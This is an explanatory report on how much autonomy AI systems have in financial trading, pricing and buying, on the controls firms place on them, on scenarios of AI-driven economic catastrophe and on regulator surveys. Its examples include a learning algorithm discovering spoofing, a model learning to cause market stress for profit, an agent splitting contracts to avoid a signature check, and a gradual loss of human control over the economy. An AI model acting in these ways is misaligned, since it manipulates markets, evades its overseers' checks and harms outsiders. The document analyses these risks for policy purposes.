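# How autonomously AI systems act in markets, and how far firms control them

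## What it means for an AI system to trade, price or buy on its own

Firms use software to trade securities, set prices and buy supplies. Some of it follows instructions a programmer wrote years ago, some learns from its own results, and some can now read a supplier's email and reply. Much of this software acts without anyone approving each order or price, and regulators, trading firms and researchers disagree about how autonomously it acts. The possible harms range from a warehouse full of unwanted stock to an economic catastrophe set off by AI systems.

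The deployer is the firm that puts an AI system to work in a market, under its own name and with its own money. The model supplier is the company that builds or hosts the underlying model. Sometimes one firm is both. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that high-speed trading firms and quantitative hedge funds tend to build their models in-house, while financial institutions mostly depend on outside vendors for the largest language models. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. Guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addresses technology providers as well as financial firms. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the financial firm and its senior managers stay responsible for following the rules even when a third party supplies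 the agent. The FCA also expects firms to show that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have", which is hard to do without a definition of autonomy.

### From information to action

Trading, pricing and buying all start with information, pass through a decision and end in an action that binds the firm.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, divides trading into three phases. The first is pre-trade research into what to trade, when and in what quantity. The second is execution, which turns the plan into orders. The third is post-trade work, which moves the cash and securities and gives supervisors their reports.

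The middle of that sequence can involve many steps. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, uses the example of a currency dealer that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. Such dealers supply liquidity, the ease with which people can buy or sell an asset without moving its price much. The dealer's system takes in market prices, its own holdings and the news, which a language model turns into signals about market mood. Other models use these signals to forecast prices, compare the dealer's holdings with the risk it is willing to take, and estimate what a trade will cost. Execution and pricing algorithms, some of which adapt as they run, then determine where, when and how to trade and how to adjust the prices clients see. Finally, automatic checks test every trade against limits on position,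 size and price.

Pricing in a shop is simpler to describe. A system takes in costs, stock, recent sales and rivals' prices, and a new price appears on the shelf or the website. Systems vary in whether a person is involved in the last step. In another of FMSB's cases, a client asks a dealer for a quote, and a tool searches the client's emails, phone calls and past trades. It finds that the client has traded much less for two months and recommends a less favourable pricing tier. Sometimes the finding goes to a salesperson as a short prompt, and sometimes it goes straight into the pricing engine with no person involved, though the information and the recommendation may be identical.

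Buying involves noticing a need, choosing a supplier, quantity and terms, placing the order, and paying. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used AI agents for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves, though technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate transactions too.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses notation to separate what an AI system recommends from what reaches the market. The system produces a "decision object" D, such as a proposed trade with its reasons and constraints. What reaches the market is q = Λ(D; A, S), where A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system can act without human approval, S measures how well people can observe and control it, and Λ stands for all the approvals, limits and checks in between. Two systems with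 the same D can therefore produce very different q. The model is a sketch, and Gong does not estimate A for any real firm, but it rightly separates how capable a system is from how much it can affect a market. A sophisticated model under strict controls may have less effect than a crude one with none.

### Four questions about control

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Both parts matter, because a system can carry out many actions without choosing any of them. A system's degree of autonomy depends on who sets its objective, who approves each action, what limits bind it, and who can stop it and how fast.

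A person nearly always sets the objective, so a useful measure of a system's autonomy is how much the objective leaves it to decide. A system told to "buy 10,000 shares by four o'clock, in proportion to trading volume" can choose when to place small orders, while one told to "make money in currencies" has to decide almost everything.

Human approval means that a person must agree before an action takes effect. AFM reports that trading by AI agents typically remains subject to "human-designed approvals and governance", but these approvals may be automatic checks that no person sees. FMSB says that traders supervise their systems and can intervene, which is weaker oversight than approving each order. Breeden calls reliance on a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic".

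Much of firms' control over AI trading systems comes from limits on what the systems can do. FMSB lists price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market, along with caps on order size and on the position or loss that a system can run up. These checks sit outside the AI model, so a strange output cannot loosen them. Retail brokers have started to set similar limits for customers' agents. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* describes ring-fenced agent accounts at the broker Robinhood, and an agent from ThinkMarkets that can place trades but cannot touch client funds.

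Such a limit caps what the deployer or its customer can lose. It does much less to limit spillover, a loss that falls on people other than the firm whose system caused it. The Bank of England points out that each firm may manage its own risk well and still fail to account for what happens to the whole market when many firms sell at once.

The last question depends on how fast a system acts and how long it takes to stop. A kill switch stops a system and cancels its outstanding orders. Suppose a trading program sends 1,000 orders a second, worth £1,000 each, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a fault and press the switch. Without a position limit, the program will have sent £10 million of orders by then. A faulty stock-control system that orders £1,200 of kettles every night would take five nights to order £6,000 worth, and someone will probably have noticed the deliveries by then.

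A system's speed isn't evidence that it is making its own decisions. The trading program in that example is extremely fast, but it may be following one fixed instruction and choosing nothing. FMSB contrasts an order router, which picks trading venues at great speed and scale but makes a fairly simple choice each time, with a trading bot meant to imitate human judgement, which is a harder task even when the bot trades less often. The language model in the currency dealer's system is so slow that the dealer keeps it several steps away from the market. Speed still matters for control, since nobody can approve a thousand orders a second.

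### Three kinds of software

A rule-based system follows instructions that its programmers wrote. Given the same inputs, it does the same thing, and someone who read the code carefully could predict its actions.

A learning algorithm adjusts its own strategy based on the results of its past actions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation. People define a reward R, and the software searches for a policy π, a mapping from situations to actions, that maximises E[Σ γᵗRₜ], the expected discounted sum of rewards over time. The discount factor γ (normally below 1) makes later rewards count for less. In trading, the reward is typically the return divided by its volatility, Rₜ = rₜ/σₜ, which is meant to reduce the system's exposure when prices swing more.

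That division of labour can produce tactics that nobody intended. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two corporate bond dealers use learning algorithms that adjust their own quotes and order sizes. One algorithm might learn that its real orders trade more easily when it places large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancels them, which is a form of market manipulation called spoofing. FMSB reports no actual case, but this would require only a reward that fails to penalise the tactic and no outside check that catches it.

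A language-model agent is a large language model with a goal and tools, such as a trading account, a payment card or a mailbox. It can break the goal into steps, look things up, write to people and change its plan. Gong treats the move from rules to prediction to agents as a widening of what firms automate, from a rule to a forecast to a whole workflow. The three kinds of automation overlap in practice, as they do in the currency dealer's system.

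Systems of the same kind can still differ in how autonomous they are. An agent that only drafts recommendations has little autonomy, however capable its model. At the other extreme, Aldridge and colleagues describe an agentic trading system that adapts its strategy and maintains its own risk controls, so it would in effect set its own limits. FMSB says that nobody in wholesale markets currently puts AI inside the control layer, and warns that doing so could create new or heightened risks for the whole market.

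### A retailer with three systems

An invented kitchen-goods retailer shows how the answers can differ within one firm. Under a simple rule, it orders 100 more kettles from its usual supplier at £12 each when stock falls below 40. A learning algorithm sets the kettle's shelf price every night, records the profit and gradually moves towards prices that earned more. The retailer also rents a language-model agent from a model supplier, and has given it a mailbox, contract templates and an instruction to secure 5,000 kettles by March for no more than £11 each.

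| | Reorder rule | Pricing algorithm | Negotiating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The programmer, who wrote the action itself | Managers, who chose profit as the measure | Managers, in a written instruction; the agent picks its own steps |
| Who approves each action? | Nobody | Nobody; a manager looks at prices weekly | A buyer signs contracts above £20,000; nobody approves emails or smaller contracts |
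| What limits bind it? | One product, one supplier, a fixed quantity | A floor of £18 and a ceiling of £30 | The £11 cap, the signature rule and access to one mailbox |
| Who can stop it, and how fast? | The warehouse manager, until the lorry leaves | The pricing team, within minutes | The buyer, at once, but not for contracts already agreed |

The reorder rule has the least human approval and the least choice. If the stock counter sticks at zero, the rule will order 100 kettles every night, but this failure is predictable and a weekly cap on orders would contain it. The pricing algorithm can choose a price, but only between £18 and £30. If it settles on £29 because shoppers have nowhere else to go, the retailer gains at their expense, so a limit written to protect the retailer's margin won't prevent the harm.

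The agent could buy all 5,000 kettles without a signature, even though it looks like the most closely supervised of the systems because a person signs its large contracts. At £11 each, the kettles come to £55,000, which could be split into three contracts of about £18,300, each small enough to need no signature. This could happen simply because three suppliers each had limited stock. The £11 cap exists only in the instruction given to the model, so nothing enforces it unless the retailer adds a separate check on outgoing contracts. Deleting the signature rule would make the agent far more autonomous without any change to the model.

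### Whether conventional trading algorithms count

Researchers disagree about whether systems like the reorder rule, which act without anyone's approval but have no choices to make, are autonomous. Gong measures autonomy as acting without human approval, so a fixed trading program scores high. Other researchers would not call it autonomous at all.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, ask when a population of AI agents amounts to a society. They require large numbers of autonomous agents with their own objectives, in sustained interaction under shared rules. Conventional trading algorithms come close, because they interact at scale under strict rules and each pursues its firm's profit, but they lack autonomy. On the paper's definition, an agent may take its goal from a user but must decide mainly for itself, whereas these programs "rigidly execute pre-programmed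 strategies". Any collective pattern therefore comes from human design choices, and the society consists of the firms that run the algorithms. Aldridge and colleagues make much the same distinction by excluding fixed-strategy trading from their survey.

This seems right for software that really is fixed, but it is less certain as a description of today's markets. AFM, citing its own 2023 study, says machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading and describes a shift from static rules to systems that adapt in real time. The Bank of England, however, found in 2025 that trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks (models that learn patterns from large amounts of data) ran them largely as rule-based systems with a person in the loop. Both can be true, because a model may learn to forecast a price while a fixed rule still turns the forecast into an order. In that case, learning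 improves the information but doesn't select the action. The currency dealer's adaptive pricing is a harder case for Lee and colleagues, because the learned part helps to select the action.

If human design were enough to show that a fixed program does not act on its own, it would also show this of a language-model agent, because people chose the agent's training data, reward and instructions. The difference between the two must be how well those people could have predicted what each would do, which is a matter of degree.

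The Bank of England reports that firms are experimenting with neural networks to develop strategies that could trade "with minimal human involvement". It says they have not got far because such models are hard to train and risky to use. A model must decide whether an asset is mispriced, when to trade and how much, while adjusting to other traders and staying within the firm's risk tolerance and the law. Learning all that takes far more good data than learning to forecast a price, and many markets don't have enough. A network that meets conditions unlike those it was trained on may also take large positions for reasons its managers cannot work out. In a 2024 survey, firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous. In June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

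FMSB is more dismissive of the worry and says that assumptions of full autonomy do not match market practice. But it defines full autonomy as operating without human supervision or intervention, which excludes almost any system that a person can switch off. Its evidence also comes from discussions with its own members, who have an interest in the answer.

Fixed programs can still be dangerous. A burst of mistaken orders can drain a market's liquidity whether or not a system chose to send them, and FMSB attributes past flash crashes (sudden, steep price falls that soon reverse) to trading technology that did not involve AI. The classification matters more for what those episodes can teach. When a fixed program runs out of control, its failure is good evidence about limits and kill switches but very little evidence about which strategy a learning system would pick.

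## Arguments that AI in markets could cause an economic catastrophe

An economic catastrophe could take either of two forms. In one, output, employment or access to essential goods falls in most sectors and stays down for years. In the other, people lose control over how most of the economy's capital, land and energy are used, even if output keeps growing. Either would be much larger than a trading program bankrupting its owner, which is seldom a disaster for anyone else.

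The financial crisis of 2008 counts as a lasting loss because US unemployment took most of a decade to return to its earlier level. The flash crash of May 2010 does not, because US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) similarly places runaway algorithms, trading outages, fraud and bias among the consequences that matter but don't threaten the financial system. The Bank of England distinguishes a stable system, which absorbs a shock and keeps supplying households and businesses with vital services, from an unstable one, which amplifies the shock. By that test, the size of a price fall is on its own a poor guide to the damage, since a 20% fall that reverses within hours does less harm than a 5% fall that stops banks lending for two years.

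Financial regulators mostly worry about a sudden crash. Some investors worry about a spiral of job losses, and some AI safety researchers worry about a slow transfer of economic decisions to machines.

### A sudden crash

The argument that AI could cause a crash is that many firms' systems may take the same action at the same time. This correlated behaviour could arise without anyone intending it if firms trade with the same few vendors' models, train their own on the same data, or converge on similar designs. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, described these risks in April 2025. Breeden repeated the concern in June 2026, saying that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress.

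The next step in the argument is a shock, which need not involve trading software. Danielsson mentions a cyber attack, a fraud and a fall in the price of AI companies' assets as possible triggers. Opinions differ about how much damage such a price fall would do. Breeden notes that borrowing to build AI infrastructure is rising rapidly and in new and complex ways. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, calls AI-driven spending fragile but sees little evidence so far that its financing could amplify a fall enough to matter for the whole economy.

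Every firm exposed to the shock must then decide how to respond. Danielsson, drawing on work with Andreas Uthemann, reduces the choice to "run or stay". Running means selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding, while staying means holding on or even buying. Running is the better choice if a crisis follows, but a mistake if none does.

A firm that could fail in a crisis should run on quite weak evidence. Suppose that running from a false alarm costs a firm c, staying through a real crisis costs it L, and the right decision costs nothing. A firm that puts the probability of a crisis at p should run whenever pL > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(L + c). If, for illustration, c is £10 million and L is £190 million, the threshold is 5%. Since a crisis largely consists of other firms running, the firm's estimate of p is mostly a guess about what the others will do.

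Human traders face the same calculation, but they interpret the news differently, panic at different times and sometimes buy because everyone else is selling. Danielsson thinks this makes a market of people more stable. Systems that share a model would tend to arrive at the same p at the same time, without needing to communicate. When one system withdraws, the price moves, and the others treat the move as information and withdraw too.

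Borrowing amplifies the selling, because falling prices force indebted funds to sell, and their sales push prices down further. This can happen even if each fund manages its own risk sensibly. Suppose a fund has £100 million of assets, £90 million of it borrowed, and its lenders limit its assets to ten times its own capital. If prices fall 2%, its assets are worth £98 million and its capital shrinks from £10 million to £8 million. It may now hold only £80 million of assets, so it has to sell £18 million. If other funds hold the same assets and their combined sales push prices down another 1%, it must sell a further £7.2 million.

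Firms that act first in a crisis also lose less. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little. The banks that waited longest, Credit Suisse and Nomura, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion by Danielsson's account. People made those decisions over days. He expects AI to shorten the same process to minutes or hours, while central banks still need days or weeks to respond. An AI system that predicts help will come too late has more reason to pull out early, so the slow official response could itself make a crisis more likely.

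In the last step of the argument, losses spread from financial markets to the wider economy. Governments, banks and large companies raise money in the core bond markets, and if those markets stop working, credit becomes scarce and expensive even for people who don't trade. The Bank of England also describes a scenario in which a trading model learns that it earns more during market stress and acts to cause that stress.

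However, markets usually recover from crashes. In October 1987, US share prices fell by about a fifth in a single day, partly because of automated selling rules, but no US recession followed until 1990. A fast crash caused by machines reacting to one another should be easier to reverse than most, because unlike in a crash caused by bad loans, the assets' underlying value hasn't changed and investors have an incentive to buy them. Exchanges can also pause trading, and central banks can lend.

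Danielsson argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. In the dangerous case, which he calls a "double coincidence", a disturbance that would be a costly nuisance on a calm day arrives when funds are already short of cash and officials are in emergency meetings. Prices may well recover, but a borrower forced to sell at the bottom doesn't get its assets back. He says AI amplifies familiar vulnerabilities rather than replacing them.

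How much AI would amplify them depends on how similar the systems are, which is the least certain step in the argument. The trading firms and hedge funds most likely to act quickly tend to build their own models, which makes them less likely to react in the same way, though the models may still learn from the same data. According to the Bank of England, AI could also have the opposite effect, because better risk management could leave fewer funds exposed to forced sales and more customised investment products could make portfolios less alike. Even Danielsson accepts that learning systems might settle on staying in the market, in which case they would absorb the shock.

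### A displacement spiral

The best-known version of the spiral is a fictional memo dated June 2028, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The memo carries a disclaimer that it is a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several of the companies it named fell after it came out.

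In this scenario, AI improves, so firms cut white-collar staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, and many take lower-paid work, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. Companies that sell to consumers see weaker sales and automate further to protect their margins. The effect on spending is large because, by Citrini Research's figures, white-collar workers make up half of US employment and drive about three-quarters of discretionary spending. The losses then reach lenders, first through loans to software companies and later through doubts about a $13 trillion mortgage market that depends on professional salaries.

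In an ordinary recession, the cause eventually corrects itself. For example, builders stop building, interest rates fall, and building starts again. Citrini Research argues that the displacement spiral has "no natural brake" because firms with falling sales have a reason to buy more AI to cut costs. Its memo gives the example of a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company's AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

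That answer works for the single company, but total spending depends on what happens to the $30 million that employees no longer receive. AI suppliers get $15 million, which they spend on chips, electricity and buildings. The company keeps the other $15 million, which it can pay to shareholders, invest or use to cut prices. Total spending falls only to the extent that the new recipients spend less of the money than the employees would have. If employees would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 50, total spending falls by $12 million, not $30 million.

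Josh Barro, a commentator rather than an economist, makes this point in *Good Things Are Good*. He imagines two married nurses who keep their jobs. In Citrini's scenario, their insurance, holidays and house purchase all get cheaper, so their real income rises and they buy other things, which creates work elsewhere. He also argues that the memo contradicts itself, because firms and households adopt AI to save so much money, yet the gains end up with a few AI companies.

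Economists also objected that productivity booms have historically fuelled growth, as Cingari (2026) reports in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm accused Citrini of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals in the memo. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, takes no side on which jobs and companies AI will disrupt, but thinks the disruption is unlikely to crash the economy and believes governments would know how to deal with a crash. He objects that Citrini uses no explicit model, so nobody can see why the economy crashes in its scenario.

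In a simple model of the spiral, each dollar of lost spending leads, through further layoffs, to another k dollars of lost spending. An initial loss S then grows to S + kS + k²S and so on, which adds up to S/(1 − k) if k is below 1. A loss of $100 billion becomes $200 billion at k = 0.5 and $1 trillion at k = 0.9. The disagreement is therefore about whether k would reach 1, the point at which losses grow without limit. Citrini Research gives no estimate of k or anything like it. In its scenario, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt also falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, which would normally slow the spiral by making mortgages and investment cheaper.

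The memo partly answers Barro's argument about nurses. In the memo, professionals who still have jobs fear losing them, so they save their extra real income instead of spending it. Cheaper goods also do little to help people with fixed mortgage payments. Past technologies created new work for people, but Citrini Research argues that AI will be able to do most of the new work too. If that is right, the historical record is a weaker guide than the economists suggest, although governments could still replace some of the lost income through taxes and transfers.

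In a more modest version of the argument, a recession would come first, for whatever reason, and firms would automate during it instead of rehiring, as they did after 2008. Gita Gopinath, the Harvard economist, told a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026) that a recession within a few years could bring job losses "much bigger" than those after the 2008 crisis. This version doesn't require a downward spiral that nothing stops, and it is easier to believe.

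Neither version requires AI to act autonomously in markets. If a company replaces 300 analysts with software, the analysts lose their salaries even if a manager approves every page of the software's output. Citrini's scenario includes shopping agents that look for lower prices without waiting for instructions, and they speed up the damage to payment companies and delivery apps, but layoffs and falling spending would reinforce each other without them. The spiral depends on how widely firms adopt AI and what happens to the money they save, so limits on trading systems, kill switches and approval rules would do almost nothing to stop it.

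### Gradual loss of control

In the third scenario, people lose control of production without any crash, because firms hand decisions over to AI systems one at a time, each for a good commercial reason.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one path to catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). Learning systems are good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and worse at pursuing what people actually want. At first the gap is small, and people close it by improving the measures and adding rules. As the economy grows more complex, they come to rely on AI systems for that work too. Shareholders still own companies on paper, but advisers they can't check tell them what the companies are doing. Christiano also described a more abrupt ending, in which many automated systems fail together during a war, a cyber attack or another emergency,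 and people can't regain control.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) describes how competition between firms could lead to catastrophe. In his story, companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions, then let it manage staff directly. The most automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than the others, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually, automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing supply all of each other's needs, forming what he calls a "production web". No single company runs the web, and any company that slowed down to consult people would lose business to one that didn't. In the worst case, the web uses up resources that people need to survive but machines don't.

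*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also argues that people would be unable to reverse the process politically. Companies and governments respond to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and profits from AI pay the taxes, that need weakens. Firms that gain from automation can also spend their money on shaping law and public opinion, so as people lose influence in the economy, they lose it in these areas too. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power or deceive its owner.

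Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a more moderate position in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They ask how far a market of AI agents is sealed off from the human economy. A failure in a sealed market stays among the agents, while a "permeable" market lets money and losses flow freely in both directions. They think the present course leads to a permeable market by default, but that people can still design around this, for example by building rules and safeguards into agent markets from the start. They do not predict a loss of control.

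Danielsson describes a similar pressure in finance, where firms that shun AI earn lower profits and their managers earn less. Regulators face no comparable pressure to keep up, so private systems can optimise against a fixed, public rulebook while supervisors are still reading PDF reports. He expects the most damaging results to be legal, such as borrowing that doesn't show up as borrowing.

The best-developed counterargument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that after a capability is invented, it takes decades to spread through an economy because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, so firms would have plenty of time to notice problems. They also argue that firms can control AI systems in more ways than by approving each action. Firms can audit systems, restrict what they can reach, monitor them and build in fail-safes,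 and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to become a large part of human work. They also dispute that competition always rewards recklessness. Among makers of self-driving cars, for example, those with better safety records have tended to do better commercially.

It's a strong reply to the idea that firms will hand over control simply because a capable system exists, but a weaker one to concerns about harm to outsiders. A carmaker loses business if its cars crash. A supplier won't lose customers just because its purchasing agent has made the economy slightly harder for people to steer, so firms face no competitive penalty for this kind of spillover. Slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument either, because they assume a gradual process. It would give people more time to act, though they might not use it.

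The early stages of a gradual loss of control would look just like ordinary automation. A firm that lets software reorder kettles can go back to ordering them itself tomorrow. Rising sales of AI software are therefore the wrong kind of evidence for a loss of control. Better evidence would be a firm that wanted to take decisions back from its software but couldn't, because no one on its staff still understood the work or because rivals would take its customers in the meantime, though one such firm would prove little.

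### Five shared premises

The crash would happen perhaps a million times faster than the gradual loss of control, but the arguments for both rely on the same five premises.

| Premise | In a sudden crash | In a gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Systems act without approval | They sell assets or withdraw funding before anyone has agreed to it | They buy, price and invest, and managers see summaries at most |
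| They act alike or in concert | Shared models, data or objectives lead them to sell together | Automated firms deal mainly with one another and pursue the same measurable goals |
| Firms cannot or will not stop them in time | Nobody can react within seconds or minutes | Each firm could stop, but would lose business by doing so |
| Law and rivals do not contain the damage | Trading halts and official lending come too late, and nobody steps in to buy | Rules lag behind practice, and rivals take the customers of any firm that holds back |
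| The damage spreads and lasts | Credit to households and businesses dries up for years | People can no longer take the decisions back |

Evidence on a premise can be relevant to one scenario but not the other. For example, a kill switch that works in two seconds is a good defence against a runaway trading program, but it doesn't help if the firm does not want to use it.

All five premises have to hold, so moderate doubt about each adds up. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The probabilities have to be conditional because the premises are connected. For example, the competitive pressure that leads a firm to drop human approval may also make it slow to switch the system off, so evidence that firms drop approval would raise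 the odds that they are slow to switch systems off.

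## What firms report about how much they delegate

The simplest way to test the first premise, that AI systems act without approval, is to ask the firms that use them. British regulators have done so four times, and researchers in Cambridge and Hong Kong have run their own surveys. Many financial firms say they use AI agents, but very few say they let those agents commit money unsupervised. It is much harder to tell from the surveys how much money the unsupervised agents control.

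### The British surveys

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75% already used AI. The median firm had nine uses for it, and the median large international bank had 49.

Firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were "semi-autonomous", meaning that the software could make a range of decisions on its own but was supposed to bring in a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, these figures mean that about 13% of all uses were semi-autonomous. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

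The firms also rated how much each use mattered, considering factors such as the money involved, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. They rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. The Bank of England doesn't say how the fully autonomous 2% fall across those ratings. They could make up as much as an eighth of the high-rated uses, or they could all be low-rated and hardly matter to anyone outside the firms.

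Percentages of uses are a poor guide to risk because they count every use equally. If a bank had 50 AI systems, of which 49 drafted documents and one quoted prices on £1 billion of bonds a day without anyone approving the quotes, it would truthfully report that 2% of its uses were fully autonomous.

The sample also had the weakest coverage of the firms that matter most to the crash scenario. UK banks supplied 50 of the 118 responses, insurers 19 and international banks 18. The remaining 31 came from all other sectors, including asset managers, brokers, exchanges, payment firms and non-bank lenders. In 2025 the Bank of England said it would try to get more responses from under-represented sectors in the next edition.

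The Bank of England published that edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of their systems. Two years earlier, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of uses.

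In the new survey, 80% of respondents had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of these agents recommend an action, and a person decides whether to take it. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

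The 2% in 2024 and the 2% in 2026 can't show a trend, because the earlier figure is a share of AI uses and the later one is a share of firms. The later figure also rests on very few firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) bases most of its detailed findings on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so 2% is about two firms and "fewer than 10%" could be as many as ten.

The survey was also voluntary and open until 31 July, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). Banks with large AI programmes have plenty to report and staff to report it, while trading firms that rely on secret strategies have less reason to describe them. If this affected who responded, the survey probably overstates how many firms use agents and may understate how much the most automated ones delegate, though nobody outside the regulators can check.

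The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of those rated highly material. What those ten firms allow their software to do therefore matters more to the financial system as a whole than what the typical respondent allows. Even if a survey showed that 98% of firms tightly control their agents, the system could still be at risk if the other 2% included a large dealer.

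### How many firms use agents

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026, draws on 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. Of these, 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms) and 149 traditional financial institutions make up the "industry" group. The rest are AI vendors and regulators.

In the industry group, 52% of respondents were adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those were still running pilots. Only 23% of the group had expanded its use beyond a trial, to the stages that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls "Scaling" or "Transforming". Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

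Two more estimates from the same year come from Hong Kong. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用* reports on a survey by the city's securities regulator of 20 large financial groups and their 78 locally licensed affiliates, which found that 30% of institutions had adopted agentic AI and 95% expected its use to accelerate. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵* reports on a survey by the research arm of Hong Kong's Academy of Finance, which found that the share of the city's financial institutions using generative AI had risen sharply to 90%.

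| Survey | Who answered | Already using agents | Piloting or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, July 2026 | 105 firms that completed the full survey | 80% | 14% planning |
| Cambridge, published April 2026 | 352 fintechs and financial institutions worldwide | 23% beyond the pilot stage | 29% piloting |
| Hong Kong securities regulator, July–August 2026 | 20 large groups and 78 affiliates | 30% | 25% piloting |
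| Hong Kong Academy of Finance, January–July 2026 | Financial institutions in Hong Kong | 13% | 56% planning |

The sixfold gap that surveys show between financial firms in London and Hong Kong probably overstates the difference in their interest in agents. The largest cause is probably that the surveys define "agent" differently, though differences in who answered and how pilots were treated also explain some of the gap. A program that searches a firm's files and drafts a reply might count as an agent in one survey and as ordinary generative AI in another. Either way, it would be far less autonomous than a program that can send the reply and agree a price.

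The Cambridge stages measure how far a technology has spread through a firm, not how many of the technology's actions need approval, so a firm could be "Transforming" with agents that only write drafts. Fifty-three percent of industry respondents spent under $100,000 a year on AI, and they still reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Many of them may have adopted agents by buying a product and switching it on.

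The uses firms report for these systems are more informative. In the Cambridge survey, the most common uses at the pilot stage or beyond were process automation (79%), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each), and customer support (74%). The Hong Kong regulator found that firms used agents mainly to retrieve information, prepare documents, write software and run operational workflows. Firms also used them in some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of human involvement. Ninety per cent of the firms it surveyed had connected AI tools to their internal systems, which makes it easier to give the tools more to do, though it doesn't make them autonomous.

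In the Cambridge survey, 55% of industry respondents named the loss of human oversight as a risk. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance pairs that risk with "collective forgetting", the gradual loss of human knowledge about how the work is done. Traditional institutions, which are closer to the systems, were more worried than regulators, by 60% to 42%. Respondents were describing a fear about the future, not a case in which a firm tried to take work back from its software and failed.

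### Models from the same few suppliers

The surveys also bear on the second premise, that many firms' systems will act alike. Outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI uses that British firms reported in 2022, a third in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among highly material systems, the ones firms consider most important, the share in 2026 was 53%. The 2024 survey didn't state this share, but outside suppliers' systems were then as likely as others to be highly material, which implies about a third. Even allowing for the different sample, that's a large increase.

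Supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Lewis Silkin reports that three companies accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with model suppliers, and three accounted for 79% of their relationships with cloud suppliers. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. The Cambridge survey found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, with many firms using more than one.

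In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, reports that in the 2026 survey only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

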